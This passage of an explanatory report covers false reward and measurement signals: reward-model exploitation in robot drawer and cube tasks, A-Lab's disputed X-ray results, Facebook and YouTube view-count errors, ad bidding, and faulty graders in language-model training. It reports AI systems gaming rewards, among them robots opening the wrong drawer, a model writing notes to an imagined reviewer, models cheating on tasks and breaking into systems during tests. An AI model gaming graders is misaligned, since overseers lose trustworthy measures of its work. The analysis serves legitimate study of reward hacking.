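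Much of the difference seems to come from showing the model failures during training. Most robot video collections consist of successful demonstrations. Schroeder and colleagues added attempts with random mistakes, and when they left these out, robots exploited the reward model more often. Lee and colleagues created failed examples from successful ones by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

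### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a fault in reward models that two standard checks miss. Before trusting a reward model, developers commonly test whether it scores successes above failures, and watch whether the robot succeeds more often as training continues.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, they counted a wrong-drawer failure. The robot first learned from demonstrations, then trained for 5,040 attempts with rewards from Robometer, a published reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward based on the simulator's record of how far the middle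 drawer had opened. They ran each version five times.

They also tested the policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. This test used three of the trained policies for each reward and 120 trials per table row. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Source of the reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
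|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record of the drawer | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

With Robometer, success in simulation rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. In the control, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Since the task, the starting policy and the learning algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards. The 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

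The same fault appeared with RoboReward 8B as the reward, where success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6. Following the training procedure published with Robometer did not prevent it. Success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. That procedure ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89 percent of the wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73 percent of the successes.

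These are false readings by the test in the first section. Robometer is supposed to output the probability that the robot carried out the instruction, and the instruction specified the middle drawer.

### Why success and failure grew together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that starts from an existing policy. The training looks for a new policy $\pi$ that maximises

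$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the original policy's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$, so optimisation is weak.

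Suppose the attempts fall into a few types. Type $i$ had probability $p_i$ before training and earns a score of $r_i$. Training chooses new probabilities $q_i$ to maximise

$$\sum_i q_i r_i - \beta \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ must equal the same constant. That makes $r_i - \beta \ln(q_i/p_i)$ equal for all types, and solving for $q_i$ gives

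$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Each type keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula simplifies to

$$q_i \approx p_i\left(1 + \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score before training. A type of attempt becomes more common if it scores above this average, even if it scores below a success.

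In the drawer experiment, for example, about 17 percent of attempts succeeded before training, with an average Robometer score of 0.64. Another 14 percent were wrong-drawer failures, which averaged 0.61. The remaining 69 percent mostly made no progress, and must have averaged about 0.18 to give the overall average of 0.32. If every attempt scored its type's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the formula would raise successes from 17 to 29 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, while other failures would fall from 69 to 48 percent. These results are close to those of the experiment, which had 27 percent successes and 25 percent wrong-drawer failures after training.

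Results from a second version of the drawer task fit this account. Luo and colleagues compared the robot's attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Over five runs, 302 failures that hadn't involved the wrong drawer became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved nothing, and the reward for opening the wrong drawer was almost as high as for opening the right one.

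Stopping training early would have limited the damage but not prevented it, because wrong-drawer failures in this version had already risen by the first check and kept rising. Stronger optimisation can have a different effect, because it favours whichever attempts score highest. In a simpler set-up, where the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of movement, wrong-drawer attempts scored highest. In one run they rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, a change that a developer would at least notice.

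The formula only approximates the main experiment, because it models changes in how common existing behaviour is, while real training also produces new behaviour. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the individual scores of 512 attempts, it predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-drawer failures. The actual rise averaged 10.2 points over eight runs.

### What the accuracy figure hid

Robometer looked accurate on the same attempts. A common measure of such a model is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Robometer reached 0.850. But the 424 failures included 352 in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these were easy to recognise. Against them, Robometer scored 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures it scored 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by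 the number of failures:

$$\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 + \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 \approx 0.850.$$

Training then shifted the robot's behaviour towards the cases where the model was weakest. The correlation that Lee and colleagues found therefore offers limited reassurance. They compared accuracy with the success rate, which also rose in the drawer task.

Robometer's scores seem to depend on the kind of task but not on which object the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction for the stored videos to "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than videos of the top one.

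### Predicting the fault before training

The rule uses only scores from the untrained policy, so it can serve as a check before training begins. Luo and colleagues tested this use on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The untrained robot mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and for stacking the correct cube.

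Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. When a decoy of nearly the same red was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and the share of attempts that ended in one rose from 20 to 69 percent. A reward based on the simulator's record of the correct cube eliminated wrong stacks.

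Luo and colleagues predicted no increase in wrong stacks for two other arrangements. One swapped the two cubes. The other kept the correct cube in the first position but trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy, which Robometer could tell apart more easily. In both arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to zero and success rose to more than 80 percent. The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues had made the prediction before training in seven of them.

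That is a strong record, but the check requires some judgement about which attempts to compare. On the drawer task, the right comparison was with the average of all attempts. In the arrangement with the swapped cubes, that comparison would have raised a false alarm, because wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. The check also catches only failures that someone has thought of in advance and labelled examples of. The labelling is manageable, at between 120 and 512 attempts per study.

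### Putting the other drawers back

Wrong-drawer attempts scored well because something in the picture had moved. To correct this, Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the picture. After each attempt, a program copies the state of the simulator and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It then redraws the eight frames and passes them to the same Robometer model. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer where it began.

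This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. With these scores, the formula predicts no increase in wrong-drawer failures. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as in the control. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, incorrect stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent.

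Two further tests showed that the improvement came from resetting the objects. Redrawing the frames without the reset did not fix the problem. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, ruined the training, and successes fell to 25 out of 512. Nearly all successful attempts (85 out of 88 before training) also nudged another drawer and so lost their reward.

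The repair needs a simulator that knows where every object is, so it can't be used on a robot that learns only in the real world, where there is no stored state to reset. A developer with such a simulator could often measure the right drawer directly, as the control did. The method is therefore most useful when listing the objects in an instruction is easier than defining success for each task.

### A laboratory that interpreted its own X-rays

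Similar problems arise with instruments other than cameras. A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make compounds that computer models predict to be stable. Its robots mix and heat powders, then record how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares this pattern with those expected from known or predicted crystal structures to determine whether the attempt succeeded. If it did not, the software adjusts the recipe and the robots try again.

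The team published its results in *Nature* in 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. According to Chemistry World, the team claimed that A-Lab had produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of A-Lab's materials was new. They found fault with the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly. In 8 cases, the structure used for the fit was not the one A-Lab had set out to make. Three compounds were correctly identified but already known. Some cases had more than one fault.

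In the most common fault, which affected 24 cases, the predicted structure had each element in its own fixed positions, but known compounds of the same or similar composition had two elements sharing positions at random. The analysis offered no evidence that A-Lab had made the ordered version. For one compound of tin, antimony and lead, the ordered and disordered versions should produce almost identical X-ray patterns. Repeating the measurement would not have helped because the error is systematic, and Leeman and colleagues point out that such cases call for a different technique.

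Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, responded with further evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction*, later published in Nature, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and report that the platform had reached the right conclusion for 36 of 40 claimed successes. The X-ray data alone were inconclusive for the other four, which the team removed from the total. The team also removed one compound from the discussion because that compound had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

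The correction effectively withdraws the claim of scientific novelty, but the two sides still disagree widely about how well the software identified the lab's products. This may partly be because Leeman and colleagues asked whether the data ruled out known materials, which is a stricter test than whether the X-ray pattern is consistent with the target. Even by the team's own count, X-ray evidence did not support a tenth of the claimed successes. Such a laboratory can't easily correct these errors by itself, because once the software records a success, nothing prompts it to try another recipe for that compound.

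## Clicks, views and conversions behind recommenders and ad bidding

The A-Lab team could reanalyse its X-ray patterns by hand, but nobody can re-examine a click, because its only trace is the record that software made at the time. Recommenders and ad bidders depend on such records. A recommender chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees, and it learns from what people click, watch and like. An ad bidder decides how much to offer for each advertising space that comes up for sale, and it learns from which advertisements led to a purchase.

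### From a laptop to a model update

Suppose someone watches a recommended video on a laptop. The platform wrote the video player, but it runs in another company's browser alongside extensions the viewer chose, and any of these can interfere with it. As the video plays, the player sends small background requests to the platform over networks that other companies run. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube View Drops Likely Tied To Ad-Block List Change* compares these requests to receipts showing that a playback started or progressed. If a request gets lost or an extension blocks it, the viewer still sees the video, but the platform may not count the view.

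The platform controls the remaining steps. It first filters out events that seem to come from bots. Google's *Understand your YouTube engagement* defines a view count as the number of "legitimate" views, but a filter can miss bot views or remove real ones. The platform then matches each view to the recommendation that prompted it, which can go wrong if the viewer noticed the video on a phone and later looked it up on a laptop. Next, it combines the matched events into a metric, such as average viewing time, and a mistake in the formula distorts every resulting value. Finally, it updates the recommender's model, sometimes before late events have arrived or the filter has removed the bot events.

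In advertising, the measurement also depends on the advertiser. The event that matters is a conversion, which is any action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and it usually happens on the advertiser's website. A small piece of code called a tag, often on the page that confirms an order, reports the conversion to the advertising platform. If a web designer deletes the tag while tidying up the site, the platform stops receiving reports even though sales continue.

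### Facebook's average viewing time

In September 2016, Facebook apologised to advertisers for overstating how long people watched videos, as Bailey reported in *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error* (2016). According to the company's explanation, quoted in ITPro's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*, Facebook had defined the average as the total time spent watching a video divided by the number of people who played it, but had actually divided by the number who watched for three seconds or more. This inflated the average because shorter views still counted toward the total time but not toward the number of viewers.

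Say 1,000 people start a video, 400 leave after 1 second and 600 watch for 10 seconds. They watch for 6,400 seconds in total. Dividing by 1,000 gives an average of 6.4 seconds, but dividing by 600 gives 10.7, which is 67 percent too high. More generally, if $N$ people start a video, $N_3$ of them stay for at least three seconds, and the total time is $T$, the reported average exceeds the correct one by a factor of

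$$\frac{T/N_3}{T/N} = \frac{N}{N_3}.$$

The size of the error therefore depends only on the share of viewers who leave before three seconds. According to ITPro, Facebook told an advertiser that the averages were 60 to 80 percent too high, which implies that 56 to 63 percent of viewers stayed for three seconds. Advertisers who later sued said the inflation was 150 to 900 percent, which implies that 10 to 40 percent stayed that long.

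Because the error varied between videos, it could also reverse their ranking. If 800 people leave a second video after 1 second and 200 watch it for 15 seconds, its correct average is 3.8 seconds, well below the first video's 6.4, but its reported average is 19. A program that moved money to the video with the longer reported average would choose the wrong one. By the test in the first section, the reported average was a false reading, because Facebook had promised a different calculation from the one it carried out.

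Bailey reported that the error did not affect what Facebook charged for video advertisements. Analysts thought agencies might have used the figure to decide how to divide their spending between Facebook and other outlets. The advertisers who sued said they had bought more video advertising than they otherwise would have, according to *Facebook Video Metrics Lawsuit Settlement*, a page by one of their law firms.

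Advertisers first sued Facebook in October 2016 and added a fraud claim after seeing its internal records. According to Cohen Milstein's *LLE One, LLC v. Facebook*, they alleged that Facebook's engineers had known of the problem for over a year, although the company had said it found the mistake about a month before disclosing it. They also alleged that several advertisers had complained in 2015 about odd results, such as average watch times of 100 percent. An average that high should require practically every viewer to watch to the end, so a simple plausibility check could have caught the error without the raw data.

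Facebook called the suit "without merit" (Fortune, 2019) and denied liability, but agreed to pay $40 million. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2019) covers US advertisers who paid for video advertisements between 12 February 2015 and 23 September 2016. Each receives a share proportional to what they spent, with a minimum of one cent. A federal judge gave final approval in June 2020. The case ended without a trial, so no court decided what the engineers knew or which estimate of the inflation was right.

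Facebook also accepted an audit by the Media Rating Council, which checks audience figures. Fortune (2017) reported that the company would hand over data including how long each advertisement appeared on screen, to the millisecond. Records that detailed let an auditor recalculate an average independently, which advertisers can't do if they see only the average itself.

### The missing desktop views of 2025

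Facebook's mistake was in its own software, but in August 2025 a change made outside YouTube seems to have disrupted YouTube's view counts. Many creators saw their counts fall sharply in the middle of the month. 9to5Google's *YouTube addresses lower view counts* reported that views on computers had dropped by around 50 percent on some channels, while views on phones, tablets and televisions held steady.

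The likely cause was a single new rule in EasyPrivacy, a volunteer-maintained list that ad blockers use to decide which tracking requests to block. The rule blocked one of the background requests that YouTube's player sends during playback. It was in force from 11 August to 10 September, according to a timeline from the ad-blocking company AdGuard reported in TechRadar's *Google says adblockers caused YouTube views count to drop*. A similar rule in another blocker's list was in force from 10 to 17 September. Geerling (2025), in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, found that his desktop views were back to roughly their old level by 19 September.

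Other measurements suggest that the audience never left. Geerling's counted views had fallen by 40 to 50 percent in a month, but his advertising revenue was flat, so his revenue per thousand views almost doubled. Likes and comments also stayed about the same, though likes would have fallen if half the audience had left. PPC Land reported that one gaming channel, Bellular News, went from 26.4 views per like to 15.4. Desktop's share of the channel's combined desktop and mobile views fell from 56 to 39.3 percent, as one would expect if mobile viewing stayed the same and the counter missed about half of desktop viewing.

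YouTube said that its viewership systems were "working correctly" and that no systemic issue was affecting creators. It listed possible explanations for lower counts, including the end of summer, competition from other videos, and ad blockers, which it said can affect the accuracy of reported views. Its liaison to creators said that the change "wasn't on YouTube's side" and pointed to an analysis that identified the block list as the cause. YouTube did not officially confirm this, but the dates fit, and seasonal habits would be unlikely to have halved viewing on computers without affecting phones. YouTube's statement that its systems worked correctly could also be true, since they may have counted every view that reached them.

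Geerling worried that the recommender might respond to the lower counts by showing the affected channels to fewer people, so that a counting error would cause a real loss of viewers. Counts on phones and televisions stayed steady, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, at least within a month. Geerling's sponsors base their offers on average views over 90 days, so even without any change in recommendations, a channel with many technically minded viewers could lose money to one whose viewers rarely block anything.

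A year later, on 24 August 2026, YouTube began counting every playback as a public view from the first frame, even when a video starts by itself because someone's cursor passed over it (YouTube, 2026). The old count survives as "engaged views", and YouTube says that its recommendations and payments have not changed. Tubefilter's *Are YouTube's viewcounts inflated?* reports that Agentio, a company that arranges advertising with creators, analysed more than 75,000 videos and found that, on average, only six in ten public views were also engaged views. At that ratio, a sponsor who still pays the old price per public view pays about 67 percent more for each engaged view than before.

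The arithmetic is the same as in the Facebook example, but here the counter works as YouTube describes. A sponsor's program that treats public views as a measure of attention pursues the wrong quantity. If it also compares videos from before and after the change, it will record growth that did not occur.

### Bidding on reported sales

Smart Bidding, Google's automated bidder, uses conversion rates to help calculate its bid in each auction, as Shah explains in *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding*. In simplified form, the bid is the value of a sale to the advertiser multiplied by the estimated chance that a click leads to one. If a tent shop is willing to pay $30 in advertising for each sale, and 4 percent of clicks lead to a sale, the bidder can offer $1.20 a click.

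If the shop's tag starts missing half the sales, the estimated rate falls to 2 percent and the offer to 60 cents. The bidder now loses auctions it should have won, so the shop gets fewer visitors and real sales fall too. Someone who looks only at the reports may conclude that demand for tents has weakened. If the tag instead reports every sale twice, the bidder offers $2.40 a click, and if it pays that price, each real sale costs $60, while the shop's reports still show $30.

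Late reports have an effect similar to missing ones. Suppose the shop gets 100 clicks a day, and each sale comes between one and five days after the click, with equal probability. Of the last 500 clicks, 20 will eventually lead to a sale, but only 8 have done so by the end of today. A bidder that treats the rest as failures estimates a conversion rate of 1.6 percent instead of 4 percent. It can correct for this by ignoring recent clicks or by scaling up their results according to the usual delay. Ignoring recent clicks makes it slow to respond to real changes, while scaling up gives wrong estimates when the delay changes, for example because customers are waiting for a holiday sale.

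Neither fault produces a warning. Unlike the agents that Kazemipour and colleagues study, a bidder cannot tell when a reading is missing, because it receives nothing both when a click leads to no sale and when a sale goes unreported.

Apple made some of these gaps permanent in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier. Purchases still happen, but advertising companies can no longer use the identifier to match a purchase in one place to an advertisement in another. Apple provides a substitute that reports some results without identifying the person, but with less detail and after a delay.

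The loss also falls unevenly. If iPhone and Android users both buy tents after 4 percent of clicks, but the platform can match only half of the iPhone purchases, a simple bidder will offer half as much for iPhone users. The error is systematic, so more data will not remove it. Advertising platforms now estimate many of the conversions they cannot observe. That reduces the bias if the estimates are good, but the bidder then learns partly from another model's estimates.

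### Telling the bidder to ignore bad days

For temporary faults, Google offers data exclusions, which make Smart Bidding ignore clicks from a chosen period. Google's *About data exclusions* gives the example of an advertiser whose conversion uploads failed from 15 to 18 October. If conversions take up to five days to arrive, the advertiser should exclude clicks from 10 to 18 October, because a click on the 10th could have led to a sale whose report was due on the 15th. The advertiser therefore excludes nine days of clicks for a four-day fault, including some clicks whose sales the system had recorded correctly.

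This is a sensible trade because the bidder loses some good readings but no longer counts clicks with unreported sales as failures. Google advises advertisers to cover at least 90 percent of the affected clicks and to act as soon as they find the fault, or before any planned maintenance.

Google says the tool does not support hotel and travel campaigns and works only with bidding strategies based on conversions or their value. Performance may still fluctuate for a few days, or for one to two conversion cycles if the fault affected a week or more of clicks. Bids and spending may drop for a while after an advertiser applies an exclusion. Google also warns that frequent or prolonged use can harm bidding, so the tool is unsuitable for a permanent gap like the one Apple created.

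Google generally advises against uploading the missing conversions later, because this can directly affect bidding. An advertiser that wants them for its reports should first apply an exclusion, wait at least five days before uploading, and then leave the exclusion in place. The exclusion does not alter the reports, so people can still misread the faulty figures in them.

Google recommends adjusting cost or return targets after an exclusion. But Google now warns in its help text that frequent manual changes to targets restart a learning phase of 7 to 14 days, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Conversion Measurement Doc Updated With Timing & Data Sources* (2026). An advertiser probably does best to make one adjustment and then wait. Someone has to notice the fault first, though, and the first sign may be a fall in reported sales that looks just like a real one.

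### Bought engagement

The false readings described so far in this section were accidents or side effects, but people also sell them. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested seven social networks for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence between September and November 2025, and reported the results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. They put up 126 posts from 28 accounts they had created, and they bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. They identified about 30,000 fake accounts, which delivered roughly 100,000 interactions. Ten euros could buy 156,000 views on X.

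The table shows how much the platforms removed. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the fake accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still present |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both figures) |
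| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement. Bluesky removed more than half the accounts but none of the engagement. Even if a platform deleted the fake engagement too, a model already trained on it would still be influenced by it. On average, about three-quarters of the fake engagement arrived within 72 hours, so a recommender that updates every day could learn from it well before a filter removed it.

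These figures measure what remained visible. A platform could leave a fake like on display while excluding it from its recommender's data, or remove it from display after the recommender had used it. The experiment did not test whether the purchases changed what other people saw.

Engagement appears to change a person's own feed. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of data from real TikTok users, which found that the app personalised 30 to 50 percent of the videos it showed, and that likes and follows led to the most personalisation. But a bot that likes videos about stoves mainly adds stove videos to its own feed. Its false signal affects other people's feeds only if it changes what the recommender learns about users in general.

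Suppose a simple recommender looks at what people watched after the tent video and recommends the most common choice. Of 50 real viewers, 10 went on to a video about knots and 6 to one about stoves. A stove seller needs only five fake accounts that watch the tent video and then the stove video. The stove video now leads by 11 to 10, and every later viewer of the tent video sees it first. With 50,000 real viewers and the same proportions, the seller would need about 4,000 accounts, so recommendations on obscure subjects take far fewer fake accounts to manipulate.

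*The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) similarly argues that running many bots is costly, but a limited number can greatly affect the prominence of one item or category. It studies recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The experiment adds bots that choose random, popular or unpopular items, or items from a single category, and compares real users' recommendations with and without them. This comparison isolates the bots' influence, which an outsider can't do on a live platform, but it omits the filters that such a platform would apply.

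Platforms try to block fake accounts at registration and remove fake engagement later. In the 2025 tests by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended automatically created accounts, while X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, which a paid service could solve. TikTok and YouTube let the researchers' software register accounts without one. TikTok told the researchers that it uses machine-learning models and dedicated teams against fake engagement. When the researchers sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts only.

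A platform may also drop an event without telling whoever produced it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts to study TikTok's recommendations. TikTok banned 5 of them towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the study there. The researchers also used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on the accounts. The viewing history matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

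Likes and follows were also often missing for accounts that were not bots if they used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The cause may therefore be a fault in how the website records actions, or a filter that discounts everything from the website, rather than a filter aimed at bots. If the recommender learns from the same records, people who use TikTok in a browser have less influence over their own feeds than people who use the app.

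## Graders and user feedback in language-model training

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is the same kind of record as a like under a video, and language-model developers also use it in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

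The developer always decides how much weight each signal gets, but often has less control over the scores themselves.

| Source of the score | How it works | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A program runs the model's code or compares its answer with a stored one | The tests, unless they come from a public collection |
| Grader model | A second language model judges the response, often against written criteria | The criteria and the choice of model, but not each verdict |
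| Human raters | Paid workers score or compare responses | The instructions, the pay and some spot checks |
| User ratings | Members of the public press a button | Which ratings to discard |
| Bought environment | A supplier provides the tasks and the grader | The choice of supplier and the inspection before use |

A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for the model to carry out. Each task comes with a grader, so a developer that buys tasks also buys the measurements of how well the model performs them.

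### The market for training environments

Barber and Denain surveyed this market for the research organisation Epoch AI, with input from 18 people at suppliers and AI developers. The suppliers include new specialist firms and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

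A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. The company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a useless $200 task wastes twelve times its price in computing, even if it introduces no errors into the model. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, but a faulty grader sold to several developers could train all their models to make the same mistake, and comparing the models would not reveal it.

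Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one supplier's founder said checking for it takes many rounds. A researcher at an AI lab complained of many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites. Suppliers find experts easily enough but struggle to manage them and check their work, and one researcher worried that contractors were using language models to write tasks.

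Developers are also building more environments themselves, to avoid paying a supplier's margin and to keep their plans confidential. These environments have faults too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix, for problems ranging from exploitable graders to broken tasks. Anthropic gives no separate figure for environments it bought. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

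Two months before the freeze, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add too many disclaimers because they earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. Later that year, after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. OpenAI had also halted some training, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its incidents. The section on agents that influence their own measurement returns to models that optimize for the grader.

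### How often graders are wrong

Public graders are easier to audit than purchased ones, and audits have found frequent errors in them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public coding benchmarks, in which between 25 and 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) collects further results. Across five benchmarks that test whether a model can operate a computer, 15.3 percent of 150 sampled "fail" verdicts were wrong. The graders of MathConstruct, which asks for mathematical objects with given properties, accepted all 127 invalid objects that auditors could test on them. Leading models found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks given only the task description.

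These figures measure different things. If a quarter of tasks have a gap in their tests, it doesn't follow that a quarter of wrong answers pass. A test suite that misses one odd case rewards wrong code only when the model writes code that fails in that case. How often this happens depends on the model, which changes during training.

Most audits leave this out because they use a fixed set of answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes a grader that worked without a reference answer. The grader caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes looked more plausible. It also rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter.

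A grader that rejects correct answers does the most harm on tasks the model rarely solves. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and if the grader rejects every attempt, the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2 percent of attempts and makes 64 attempts. With a perfect grader, the chance that none passes is $0.98^{64}$, about 27 percent. If the grader rejects 49 percent of correct answers, the pass rate falls to about 1 percent and the chance that none passes rises to 52 percent.

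### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose a grader passes correct answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$. If the model is right with probability $p$, its average score is

$$pt + (1-p)f = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, the score still rises when the model improves, so the errors weaken the signal without reversing it. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, an improvement raises the score 70 percent as much as it would without grading errors, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many attempts. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* reports that Rad and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2026 for a simple model of training.

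Experiments suggest that real training tolerates a lot of random grading error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40 percent of a grader's verdicts on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy still rose from 5 percent to 72 percent, compared with 75 percent when all the verdicts were correct.

The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but a test suite that misses a fault misses it every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs a simple example. A language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits and write out the resulting twelve, but the grader checks only the last two. Every correct answer passes, but so does a response that gets the last pair right and guesses the other ten digits. Each of those digits has two possible values, so such a guess has only a 1 in 1,024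 chance of being fully correct.

The formula from the robot section, which multiplies the old probability of each type of attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows how training changes the use of such a loophole. Suppose that at first 10 percent of answers are correct and pass 90 percent of the time, 5 percent use the loophole and always pass, and the rest always fail.

| Stage | Correct | Loophole | Other wrong answers | Average score |
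|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.14 |
| Weak optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$) | 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.50 |
| Strong optimisation ($\beta = 0.05$) | 21% | 79% | about 0% | 0.98 |
| Very strong optimisation ($\beta = 0.02$) | 1% | 99% | about 0% | 1.00 |

The share of correct answers triples and then collapses while the average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would have no reason to stop training.

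An anonymous 2026 study, cited in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, made half of the training graders too permissive, and the model's true capability fell by 7 points. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger cause training to plateau or collapse. Errors that are tied to particular problems and that the model cannot trigger either gradually reduce its accuracy or do limited damage. Most audits report an overall error rate, but a buyer cannot tell from that rate which of these effects to expect.

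### Faults between the grader and the model

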